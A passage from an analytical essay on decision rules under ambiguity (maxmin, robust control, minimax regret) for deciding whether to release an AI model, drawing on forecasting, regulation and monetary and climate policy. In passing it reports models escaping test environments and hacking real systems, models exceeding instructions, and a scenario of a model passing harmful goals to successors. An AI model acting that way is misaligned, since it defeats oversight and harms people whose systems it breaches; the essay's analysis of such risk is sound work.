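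Experts with unusually high estimates are worth listening to because one of them may have noticed a route to catastrophe that the others missed, and the record of AI forecasts shows that most forecasters can be wrong in the same direction. But under maxmin, a single high estimate can decide the outcome. Anyone who opposes a release could therefore block it by giving a high enough estimate, while a supporter gains nothing by giving a very low one.

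Suppose one expert puts *p* at 10% and the developer gives that expert a 1% chance of being right. A Bayesian who would otherwise put *p* at 0.0003 gets an average of about 0.0013 and releases in stages. A maxmin developer has to either include the estimate and hold, or ignore it completely. With variational preferences, the developer can include the estimate but attach a penalty to it. Staged release has an expected payoff of −9.4 at *p* = 10%, so a penalty above 9.4 stops this one expert from forcing the developer to hold.

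Dropping the highest 5% of risk estimates would make manipulation harder, but it could also discard the estimate of the one expert who has found a real risk. It is better to include an estimate only if the expert can give a causal explanation that others can examine and that fits the known evidence. This rule would exclude some sound intuitions that experts cannot explain, but it would prevent a high estimate alone from blocking a release.

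### Named causal models and weak assumptions

A developer can also build the set from structured models. Suppose analysts have three rival explanations for an AI model's misbehaviour in tests. If the cases are isolated slips, *p* is 0.0003. If the AI model tends to exceed its instructions only on long tasks, *p* is 0.002, and if it does so in all settings, *p* is 0.008. A maxmin developer holds because of the third explanation, but would release in stages if the evidence ruled that explanation out. Reviewers therefore know to examine it first.

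This works only if the explanations are mutually exclusive. If they described separate routes to catastrophe, all three could be real, and the total probability would be about 0.01. A developer that used only the highest figure would then underestimate the danger.

Naming the explanations also helps testers find more informative tests. Kaur shows that the value of a clean result depends on how much more likely that result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, would succeed 90% of the time against a model with the general tendency and 10% of the time against one without it. One unsuccessful campaign would then cut the odds that the model has the tendency by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark for a harm that occurs on 1 prompt in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.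 A campaign that succeeded equally often against models with and without the tendency would provide no evidence.

The 90% and 10% rates are illustrative. A developer would have to estimate such rates itself, perhaps by running the campaign on models it had trained to have the tendency.

Analysts who can't defend a complete causal model may still be able to defend weaker assumptions. Econometricians call the result partial identification, where the data and assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a range but not to a single value. Stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Dominitz and Manski therefore recommend checking how the conclusions change as the assumptions become stronger or weaker.

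Their main example is surveys that some people do not answer. Suppose the answers lie between 0 and 1, and a share *m* of people do not reply. The average for everyone is

(1 − m) × average of those who replied + m × average of those who did not

Without further assumptions, the average among people who did not reply could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall average lies in a range of width *m*, the share of people who did not reply. Recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, which makes the range more than 98 percentage points wide. Asking more people does not narrow the range if the response rate stays the same. Pollsters can narrow it with a bounded-variation assumption, which limits how much the people who did not reply can differ from those who did.

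Safety tests have a similar gap, because analysts cannot study every condition in which people will use a model. Let *a* be the probability of the flaw under the conditions they have studied, *b* the probability under other conditions, and *m* the chance that use after release goes beyond the studied conditions. Then

p = (1 − m) × a + m × b

Suppose *a* is 0.0003 and *m* is one half. With no assumption about *b*, *p* could be as high as 0.5. If the analysts can defend the assumption that *b* is at most ten times *a*, the upper limit on *p* falls to about 0.0017 and a maxmin developer releases in stages. The developer would release in stages for any assumed multiple from about 2 to 39, and would release fully only if the multiple were smaller.

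This gives the developer and its critics something specific to argue about. They could look at how much worse earlier models behaved in use than under test, and ask whether a multiple of 10 or 40 is more plausible. The bounds are less secure than those for a survey, because a pollster can count the people who did not reply, while a developer has to guess *m*, and *a* is uncertain too. The bounds are mainly useful for showing how strong an assumption each decision requires.

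### Harms that nobody has imagined

All these methods require the developer to list the possible outcomes first. If the list contains only cyberattacks and stolen weights, no set of probabilities over it covers any other kind of catastrophe. The developer can add an entry for "any other catastrophe", but has little basis for giving it a probability, because experts have no particular event to judge and analysts have no causal chain to model.

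That probability can still determine the decision. Suppose the listed routes to catastrophe have a combined upper limit of 0.003. A maxmin developer releases in stages if its upper limit for all other catastrophes is below 0.003 and holds if it is above. An unimagined catastrophe could also do more damage than the example assumes. If staged release risked a loss of 994 instead of 99.4, the developer would hold at any upper limit above about 0.0006.

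A set of probability distributions has one advantage over a single distribution here. Dominitz and Manski point out that when a Bayesian adds a new possibility, the others must lose some probability, because the total has to remain 1. Someone using a set can keep all the earlier distributions and add new ones. Writing and assessing scenarios can also add particular harms to the list of possibilities, but there will always be others that nobody has thought of.

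Precautions that do not depend on the type of harm can help with harms that a developer did not predict. For example, a developer that releases a model in stages and can still withdraw it may be able to stop such a harm, provided the harm develops slowly enough for someone to notice.

### Whether arbitrary judgment returns

A critic could say that the developer has gained nothing by replacing a single probability that nobody could justify with an upper limit that nobody can justify either. Starting from the same point estimate of 0.0003, the methods above produced upper limits from 0.0013 to 0.5. A company that wanted to release its model could look for a method that gave an upper limit just below 0.006.

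Blesch and Eisenhauer try to make the choice less arbitrary by comparing sets of different sizes before seeing any data. They calculate how well the decisions based on each set would perform under every possible truth, then choose the size that performs best. But which size is best depends on the decision rule used to judge performance, so the dispute about decision rules also affects the choice of set. In their urn example, the cautious guess ranks above the sample share under maxmin and minimax regret, but below it if every possible share of black balls gets equal weight.

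Defenders of ranges can reply that outsiders could audit a range if the developer stated its rule for including causal accounts. For example, a company could include every account that two of its five outside reviewers consider consistent with the evidence, and take the highest probability that any of these accounts supports. Outsiders could check whether the company followed the rule, apply the rule to the next AI model, and see which account determined the result. The company would have to fix the rule before seeing the test results, and it would matter who inside the company set the range.

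Outsiders can also audit a point estimate if the developer publishes the calculation behind it, but they have to judge how much weight each account deserves. With a range, they only have to judge whether each account belongs in the set. In the release example, they can stop once they find one credible account that puts *p* above 0.006, because a maxmin developer holds the model whether the upper limit is 0.01 or 0.27. The developer still has to use judgment, but usually needs less precision than for a point estimate, unless the range ends close to a switch point. If a company submits a range with an upper limit of 0.0059, reviewers should first check which accounts it left out.

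## The objection that worst-case rules are too cautious

Under maxmin, the developer holds the AI model if even one credible account puts *p* above 0.006, however well the evidence supports lower values. Critics call this overcautious for different reasons. Some say that a wide enough ambiguity set always contains a disaster, so the rule forbids everything. Others say that the developer looks only at the worst probability model and so ignores large gains under the rest. Still others say that the developer wrongly treats holding as safe.

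The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made versions of all these complaints about worst-case rules in regulation. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says such a rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it will probably reduce well-being, although he finds it attractive under some conditions.

### A disaster in every set

In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein objected that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which officials who wanted to eliminate every worst case might have to keep people at home day after day.

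Maxmin ranks the options by their worst cases, and one always comes out least bad, so the developer can always make a choice. But if the set of probabilities is very wide, evidence stops affecting that choice. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, staged release has a worst case of −99.4 and full release has one of −999, so the developer holds the model back regardless of its test results. If holding could also end in near-certain catastrophe, for instance at a rival company, every option is terrible in the worst case and the rule gives little useful guidance.

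Much of Sunstein's criticism applies to Wald's harsher rule, which ignores probabilities. In his example, one option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Wald's rule picks the second option, which seems absurd. Maxmin compares expected payoffs, so when the odds are known, it uses them and picks the first.

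The difference also matters when regulators know only that a probability lies within a narrow range. Sunstein gives the example of a terrible outcome with a probability between 0.02% and 0.05%, which an unqualified worst-case rule could require regulators to eliminate at any cost. If *p* lies in that range, the developer still holds under Wald's rule. Under maxmin, the developer releases in stages, because the worst case is 0.55 for staged release and 0.5 for full release.

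Some economists say that worst-case rules make sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this argument when nobody can assign probabilities, because the argument depends on having them. He accepts a version of it when people know that all the plausible probabilities are small.

Defenders of worst-case rules usually answer the charge of paralysis by bounding the set of scenarios the rule considers. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a form of the precautionary principle, would count only "realistic" threats. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already assigned it some sort of probability. Defenders of bounded sets therefore concede part of the Bayesian case, but not that each threat needs a single probability.

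Bounds can be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Sunstein notes that regulators should adopt it without asking where in that range the benefits fall. A developer could reason the same way if neither switch point fell inside its range for *p*, but the range from 0.0001 to 0.01 contains both.

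A worst-case rule with a bounded set of probabilities doesn't protect against probabilities outside that set. A developer that sets the upper limit at 0.005 releases in stages, expecting a payoff of at least 0.1. If the true probability is 0.05, the expected payoff is −4.4.

### Gains under the other models

Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, illustrates the complaint about lost gains with a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%. You can pay $50 for a bet that returns $110 on heads, or the same amount for one that returns $110 on tails. At least one of these bets makes money on average whatever the coin's bias, and if the coin is fair, both gain $5 on average. But each bet loses $6 on average in its own worst case, so a maxmin planner refuses both.

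As with the repair tool, the planner goes wrong by judging the bets one at a time, since taking both costs $100 and returns $110 for certain. If the rules allow only one bet, the planner can hedge by tossing a coin to choose between them, as in Ellsberg's Urn I, and gain $5 on average. Minimax regret alone does not solve the problem, because someone who follows it and can neither take both bets nor choose by coin toss also declines. Declining has a largest regret of $16, compared with $22 for either single bet.

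Weisbach also asks whether the public should want officials to refuse such bets on its behalf. He cites Stefan Trautmann's review of the urn experiments, which found that aversion to ambiguity varies greatly with how it is measured. People may even seek ambiguity when events are unlikely or the outcomes are losses. A catastrophe is both unlikely and a loss, so the urn experiments are weak evidence that people would want a worst-case rule for it. Someone could still defend the rule on other grounds, such as irreversibility.

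The second complaint applies only partly to the release example. A maxmin developer does count the ordinary benefits of release, because even at *p* = 0.01 the AI model has no flaw 99% of the time. If staged release were worth slightly more than 1 without the flaw, instead of 0.6, the developer would release in stages. But the developer ignores any gain whose probability might be zero. Sunstein calls the best of these gains "miracles", and thinks regulators who eliminate the worst cases of artificial intelligence would also lose extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

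Suppose that either kind of release might lead to a medical breakthrough worth 100, whether or not the AI model has the flaw. The chance is 1% in the reference model, but the developer cannot rule out any value from 0 to 10%.

| Rule | Full release | Staged release | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin (lowest expected payoff) | −9.00 | −0.40 | 0 | Hold |
| Robust control with θ = 100 | −201 | 1.18 | 0 | Staged release |
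| Robust control with θ = 20 | −837 | −0.07 | 0 | Hold |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 9.0 | 0.4 | 10.9 | Staged release |

Under maxmin, the breakthrough does not affect the decision, even if it were worth a million, because the worst-case model assigns it zero probability.

Replacing the hard worst case with a penalty lets the gain count in part. The breakthrough adds 1 to the expected payoff under the reference model, but it adds only 0.63 to the value of staged release when θ is 100 and 0.20 when θ is 20, because the opponent incurs little penalty for making a rare gain rarer. However, the developer gives up the simple guarantee that maxmin provides over a stated range and has to defend its choice of θ.

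Regret counts the gain in full, which creates the opposite danger. Without staged release, the developer would choose between full release, where the largest regret is 9, and holding, where it is 10.9. It would release fully, and accept a possible expected loss of 9, because of a breakthrough that might have no chance of happening. Anyone who wanted a release could therefore get the rule to favor it by proposing a large enough benefit that nobody could disprove.

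Sunstein mentions experiments on how to distribute goods in which most participants compromised by choosing the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a minimum. A developer could likewise choose the option with the highest expected payoff at its point estimate, among those whose worst case stays above some floor. With a floor of −0.5, it releases in stages, because the worst case of full release falls below the floor and staged release has a higher expected payoff than holding. With a floor of 0, it holds. Gains above the floor still affect the choice under this rule, but the developer has to justify the floor.

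Sunstein argues that the case for a worst-case rule depends mainly on how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives and on what people lose by avoiding it. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought such a rule suited people who care little for anything above the minimum it guarantees. If a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, banning it makes little sense. In the release example, full release could lose ten times as much as holding would give up, so the rule has more appeal, though much less if the breakthrough is a serious possibility.

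Sunstein still considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, when the odds of a catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

### When holding is not safe

The release example has so far set the payoff of holding at 0, which is hard to defend. People who protect computer systems may need the withheld model to find weaknesses before attackers do, or a less careful rival may take the lead. Suppose the developer knows only that holding causes a loss between 0 and 0.5 and that staged release would avoid this loss.

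| Option | Worst case if holding costs nothing | Worst case if holding may cost up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Staged release | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Hold | 0 | −0.5 |

A maxmin developer now releases in stages, even though the rule, the range for *p*, and the payoffs of both kinds of release are unchanged. Much apparent overcaution therefore comes from the developer's mistake of describing only one option as ambiguous, not from the rule.

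The new result is sensitive to the assumed values. The developer holds again if the largest possible loss from holding is 0.4 or less, or if the top of the range for *p* rises above 0.011. The developer also holds if staged release causes more than a fifth of the loss from holding, as it might if the first stage left out most defenders.

Only harms that depend on the developer's decision matter. If a rival's model is dangerous whatever the developer does, that danger lowers the worst case of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. To count the rival as a reason against holding back, the developer has to show that holding back would make the rival more dangerous or leave people less able to defend themselves.

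*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) derives a cautious policy from one-sided ambiguity. It models cheap, low-quality content produced with AI. It proposes that a planner facing unknown probabilities should use maxmin, and concludes that the best policy is then "inherently more precautionary", with higher taxes and stricter caps. This follows if the planner is unsure only about how much harm the content does. A planner who was also unsure how much good content a tax would suppress could find that the worst case called for a lower tax. Robust policies in monetary economics are sometimes bolder than ordinary ones, so caution is not inherent in the method.

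Regulators can make the same error without a formal rule. According to Weisbach, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser found that the US Food and Drug Administration is strongly biased against approving potentially beneficial drugs whose harms are uncertain, and they believe the social losses are large. Refusing a drug also has uncertain consequences, since some patients would have benefited from it.

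### Open models and delayed releases

Opponents of AI restrictions often argue that holding back causes harms that are easy to miss. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) applies this argument to open models, whose weights anyone can download. It argues that if companies publish only their weaker models, everyone else will have to rent the best AI from a few firms, which it calls "digital feudalism". Outsiders could not inspect these models for hidden faults, adapt them to local needs, or run them without exposing private data to the developer.

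The essay accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But it argues that risk depends on confidence in the estimates as well as on the probability and size of the harm. It concludes that governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict them only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. It still supports restricting technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use, and accepts outside evaluations before release if they prove necessary.

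The harms of concentration belong in the payoff of holding, and a developer that leaves them out will be too cautious. But the proposed test of confidence puts the whole burden of ambiguity on the case for restriction. Suppose the developer may restrict its model only if every plausible value of *p* supports doing so. Full release is best when *p* is 0.0001, so the developer releases fully, and its expected loss is 9 if the true value is 0.01. This test is as one-sided as assuming that holding does no harm, and the developer could not correct the mistake after publishing the weights.

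The evidence has also changed since August 2025, when the essay stated that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from several leading companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and in some cases hacked into real systems. These incidents make serious cyber harm from an unrestricted model much harder to dismiss, although they do not answer the point about concentration.

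*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, makes a different argument, about the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to the public. A company that delays a release usually keeps using the model for its own research. The model helps build a more capable successor, which helps build the next. If one of these models has harmful goals, it can pass them on to its successors long before any of the models is released, so a safety check just before public release may come too late.

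Delay also means that the public gets fewer, larger improvements, which leave people less time to understand the technology and prepare for it. This part of the argument depends on how harm grows with the size of a jump. If one large jump did as much damage as two jumps of half the size, delay would not add to the harm in this way. If damage grew with the square of the jump's size, the large jump would do twice as much damage as the two smaller ones together.

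The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it calls the effect over the following years unclear. It says the biggest drawback of early release may be that other companies can use a public model to speed up their own AI research. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use, but its author is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do net harm.

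In the release example, "hold" covers two choices. If a company withholds a model from the public but uses it freely for research, holding may have serious downsides, for the reasons the essay gives. A company that also restricts internal use avoids some of these downsides, but loses more of the benefit and may fall further behind its rivals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports Anthropic's related view that policies against dangerous releases may also need to address the pace of development.

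### Anthropic and the lone pause

Anthropic's policy used to treat pausing as the safe default. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The overall danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The policy says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to keep the absolute risk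 from its models below an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do.

Ambiguity about the company's own models also played a part. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. In such cases the company added the safeguards as a precaution, which it could do at a reasonable cost. It withdrew its promise to adopt later safeguards unilaterally where these might be much more expensive or even impossible for one company. Sunstein would recommend roughly this approach of taking inexpensive precautions but reconsidering them when they become very expensive.

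Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, agree that the collective action problem is real, but fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the old commitment had an exception in a footnote, which let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins with weaker commitments and promises stronger ones only if it has a clear lead or its competitors also have strong safeguards.

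Later delays give some idea of what a company loses by pausing alone. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its newest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards and limiting employees' use of it. He called such delays costly and said that this one could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. OpenAI had also withheld a model that autumn and released another seven weeks later. Companies can evidently withstand delays of this length, but these cases are weak evidence about whether one of them could stop for a year.

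The length of the delay matters a lot in the release example. Suppose the loss from holding builds up evenly, to as much as 0.5 over a year. The loss over six weeks is then at most about 0.06. If work during those weeks cuts the potential damage of staged release by more than about 6%, a maxmin developer should wait and then release in stages. To justify a year's delay, the work would have to cut the damage by more than half.

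### Rivals as a reason for any release

Once a developer may count the harm from holding, it can use its uncertainty about rivals to defend almost any release. If a rival's catastrophe would also be a loss of 1,000, and holding might raise the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,500, then holding has a worst case below staged release's −0.4, and a maxmin developer chooses staged release. If holding and staged release might each raise the chance by one percentage point, their worst cases are −10 and −10.4, so full release, at −9, becomes the best option. Nobody can measure such small changes in a competitor's behaviour, so a company can always claim that they would occur.

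A company can justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the danger, just as an expert can block one by naming a very high value of *p*. The company's argument is more of a problem because the company earns money from releasing models. Williams and Freund warn that the old escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Under the new policy, if such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. These steps make the argument visible, but the company still does most of the assessment itself.

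Developers can also create the competitive pressure they fear. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the industry to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also accepts that a company that takes the lead to set an example of safety speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that such a company pushes others to race too. A developer that takes its rivals' speed as given will overestimate the disadvantage of holding, since part of that speed is a response to its own.

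Suppose two developers each have a model like the one in the example, and each fears that it could lose up to 0.5 by holding because the other may go ahead. Both therefore release in stages, and their combined worst case is −0.8. If both had held, neither would have lost a lead to the other, and the worst case from this source would have been 0. Each developer applied the worst-case rule correctly, but by that same rule their combined result is worse than if both had held.

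One remedy is to apply the same standard to both sides. If a company accepts a high value of *p* only with a causal account that reviewers can examine, it should require the same kind of account before accepting a large loss from holding. It would have to name the rival, explain what the rival would do differently because of the delay, and say why staged release would not be enough. Amodei's own essay offers some evidence against the largest claims of loss. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei argues there are other ways to restrain China and that the existing advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

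Better information about rivals can also change the decision directly. If a regulator could show each developer that the other was holding, the possible loss from holding would fall below 0.4, and both would hold under the same rule that had led them to release.

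## How robust rules have performed in monetary policy, climate policy and simulation

Economists have worked out robust rules in detail for interest rates, carbon emissions and some small simulated decisions. Their results show how cautious these rules are, and a few also show how much performance the rules lose when the reference model is right. All of these comparisons come from models, so they do not show how well real institutions would do with such rules.

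### Interest rates

In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works should use less of it. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by one percentage point, and raising its interest rate by *x* points lowers inflation by *bx*. The bank does not know *b*, but gives it a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. If the loss is the square of the remaining gap, the expected loss is

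(1 − x)² + σ²x²

The term σ²x² is the uncertainty that the move adds, which grows with its size. The loss is lowest at x = 1/(1 + σ²). A bank with no doubt about *b* raises its rate by a full point, while a bank with a σ of 0.5 raises it by 0.8. This is a Bayesian result and involves no aversion to ambiguity.

Brainard's result depends on the squared loss, so it does not carry over to the release example, where only the average value of *p* matters to a Bayesian.

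Robust control often leads a central bank to make larger policy moves, because the worst case is often that inflation persists. Suppose inflation will be *a* points too high next year unless the bank acts. The bank can remove *x* points, and its loss is (a − x)² + 0.5x², where 0.5x² is the harm from higher interest rates. If *a* is 1, the best *x* is 0.67. A Bayesian who thinks *a* could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, with an average of 1, also chooses 0.67. A maxmin planner prepares for 1.2 and chooses 0.8. This lowers the worst-case loss from 0.51 to 0.48, but raises the loss from 0.33 to 0.36 if *a* is 1.

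Studies of more realistic models differ on whether robust policies are more or less aggressive than ordinary ones. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found that robust policies were more aggressive in most cases but not all. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found that guarding against errors in a model's dynamics made policy less aggressive.

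Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, traced such differences to the kind of error the planner guards against. They used a two-equation model of the American economy in which the bank responds to inflation and the output gap, the difference between actual and sustainable output. They first derived an "extremely robust" rule, which guards against errors of almost any size and form. It raises the interest rate by 3.1 points for each point of inflation and by 1.41 points for each point of the output gap.

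This rule could make the economy unstable even if the model's true parameters were close to their estimates, inside a 20% confidence region. The Taylor rule, with responses of 1.5 and 0.5, kept the economy stable throughout a 60% region. The robust rule failed because its ambiguity set modeled errors as outside shocks. It did not reflect that uncertainty about the effect of interest rates, which Brainard studied, matters more when the bank moves rates further.

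Onatski and Williams then used data to estimate how wrong the model might be, including errors in its coefficients, its time lags and the early statistics central banks rely on. They calculated the best simple rule for each of several ways of handling these errors.

| How the bank handles doubt | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Averages over models, with few prior assumptions | 1.75 | 0.25 |
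| Averages over models, assuming instability is unlikely | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Prepares for the worst case, assuming instability is unlikely | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The Bayesian bank is more cautious than a bank that ignores doubt under one set of prior assumptions and more aggressive under the other. The worst-case bank does almost the same as the bank that ignores doubt. Without the assumption that instability is unlikely, the worst-case method cannot rank the simple rules, because the economy becomes unstable in the worst case under every rule. A developer whose range for *p* runs from 0 to 1 has a similar problem.

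When Onatski and Williams assumed that instability was unlikely, the rule that ignores doubt had an expected loss of 33.1, only modestly higher than the 29.7 for the best Bayesian rule of the same simple form.

They also found that the most damaging errors were very slow changes, such as a lasting rise in inflation, which their short-run model was not built to describe. When they considered only errors that play out over business cycles of 6 to 32 quarters, the robust rules became less aggressive, and the worst-case rule changed most. Much of the aggressiveness had therefore come from guarding against events outside the model's scope.

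These calculations all consider departures from a single reference model. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998) instead compared rules across four different models. Simple rules that set the change in the interest rate, rather than its level, did nearly as well in each model as the best rules for that model. More complicated rules tuned to one model typically did poorly in the others. The paper did not test worst-case rules, but it shows the danger of guarding only against models close to the reference. A developer that tailors its safeguards to one account of how a catastrophe would happen takes a similar risk.

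### Climate policy

In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock, Hansen and a co-author apply the penalty form of robust control to climate change. They model a planner who decides how much carbon to emit and how much to spend on research into green technology. More research raises the chance of a breakthrough that ends emissions. At some point between 1.5°C and 2.5°C of warming, the planner also learns how much damage severe warming would do.

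The reference model weights 144 climate models equally. An imagined opponent can change these weights, as well as the probabilities of economic growth, severe damage and a breakthrough, but incurs a relative entropy penalty for doing so. The table shows the planner's initial choices.

| Concern about error | Penalty parameter | Research spending, share of output | Emissions, billion tonnes of carbon a year |
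|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 0.63% | 9.32 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1.44% | 9.01 |
| Strong | 0.05 | 3.34% | 8.48 |

Strong concern about error makes research spending more than five times as high but cuts emissions by only 9%. Most of the increase comes from doubt about the technology, which by itself raises research spending to 2.23% of output. Doubt about the climate models by itself raises it to only 0.64%.

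Doubt about whether research will succeed leads to more of it, because a breakthrough would end the planner's exposure to uncertain climate damage, and a more worried planner values that more highly. This outweighs the effect of the opponent, who makes research look less attractive by delaying the breakthrough. With strong concern, the planner acts as if the breakthrough has a 22% chance of coming before the news about damage, compared with 60% in the reference model.

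The extra spending shrinks again if the planner becomes worried enough. In a simpler version where only the timing of the breakthrough is ambiguous, research spending rises from 0.75% of output with no concern to 2.88% at a penalty parameter of 0.01, then falls to 1.55% at 0.007, still about twice the level with no concern. It falls because the opponent delays the breakthrough so long that research looks less worthwhile. Pessimism about the payoff also led the maxmin developer to refuse the repair tool. A developer that used robust control to set its safety research budget might therefore not keep raising it as its concern about error grew.

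Barnett and colleagues describe their model as highly stylised and their numbers as illustrations. They calculate what a planner worried that the reference model is wrong would choose, but not how much that planner would lose if it were right.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* comes closer to measuring this because it tests each policy under 100 model structures, treating each structure in turn as the truth. The structures combine different socioeconomic scenarios, climate models, abatement costs and estimates of the damage from warming. The researchers tested the best emissions policy for each structure in this way and ranked the 100 policies by their largest regret.

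The winning policy reaches net-zero carbon emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and a policy that maximises average welfare with equal weight on every structure takes nearly 30 years longer. Under the winning policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the policies, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst combination of policy and structure.

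Fast cuts perform best because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and about 15 times as much in the worst case. The largest regrets come from model structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the result depends heavily on including them. Fast cuts still cause some regret whenever damage turns out to be mild.

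The policy with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, which the researchers take as a sign that the result does not depend on considering only the worst case. But minimising average regret is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare if both use the same units, weights and list of policies. The gap of nearly 30 years must therefore come partly from something other than aversion to regret. One possible source is how the researchers measured regret, and another is that they calculated the equal-weight policy separately from the 100 candidates.

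The researchers also had few models of abatement costs to choose from, so the study covers uncertainty about the harm from warming much better than uncertainty about the cost of preventing it. The policies never change in response to new information.

### Bus engines and trapped slot machines

Simulations can measure both sides of the trade-off because the researcher sets the true distribution. Blesch and Eisenhauer used a well-known problem in which the manager of a bus fleet decides each month whether to maintain an engine or replace it. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, and the manager estimates future mileage from past records. The manager can treat the estimate as true or use one of the robust rules, which are designed for the worst distribution in a confidence set.

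The robust manager expects heavier use and replaces engines later. In one simulated bus, the point-estimate rule replaces the engine after 20 months, and a robust rule with a 95% set replaces it four months later. When mileage followed the worst distribution in that set, the point-estimate rule did about 14% worse than its user would have expected. The 14% does not measure the gain from switching to a robust rule.

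The robust rules did better than the point-estimate rule only when the error in the estimate was large enough, and did worse when it was smaller. A rule built on a 50% set did better once the true distribution was as far from the estimate as the edge of a 20% set. A rule built on a 95% set did better only once the true distribution was as far from the estimate as the edge of a 50% set.

When Blesch and Eisenhauer chose the size of the set before seeing any data, the best confidence level was 36% under maxmin and 10% under minimax regret. With equal weight on every possible truth, the best level was zero, which means trusting the estimate. A 95% set was too large even by the maxmin standard, because preparing for everything in it made the rule perform badly in the cases that mattered most. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the costs in the original problem so that mileage would affect decisions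 more, and the best levels would probably differ in another problem.

The experiments in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* involve a loss closer to a catastrophe. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a gambling machine, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a safe world the arms differ only in these odds, but in a risky world the better-paying arm also occasionally costs the agent 1,000.

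Both kinds of agent start with ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agent also assigns a probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent applies a worst-case rule to that possibility. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
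|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule does much better than a Bayesian who is confident and wrong, but no better than one with accurate beliefs. Thompson sampling, a standard method that adds random exploration, barely helped the mistaken Bayesian. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. It lost 0.4 on average each time it chose the worse arm, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such choices. It could learn that the better arm was safe only by pulling it.

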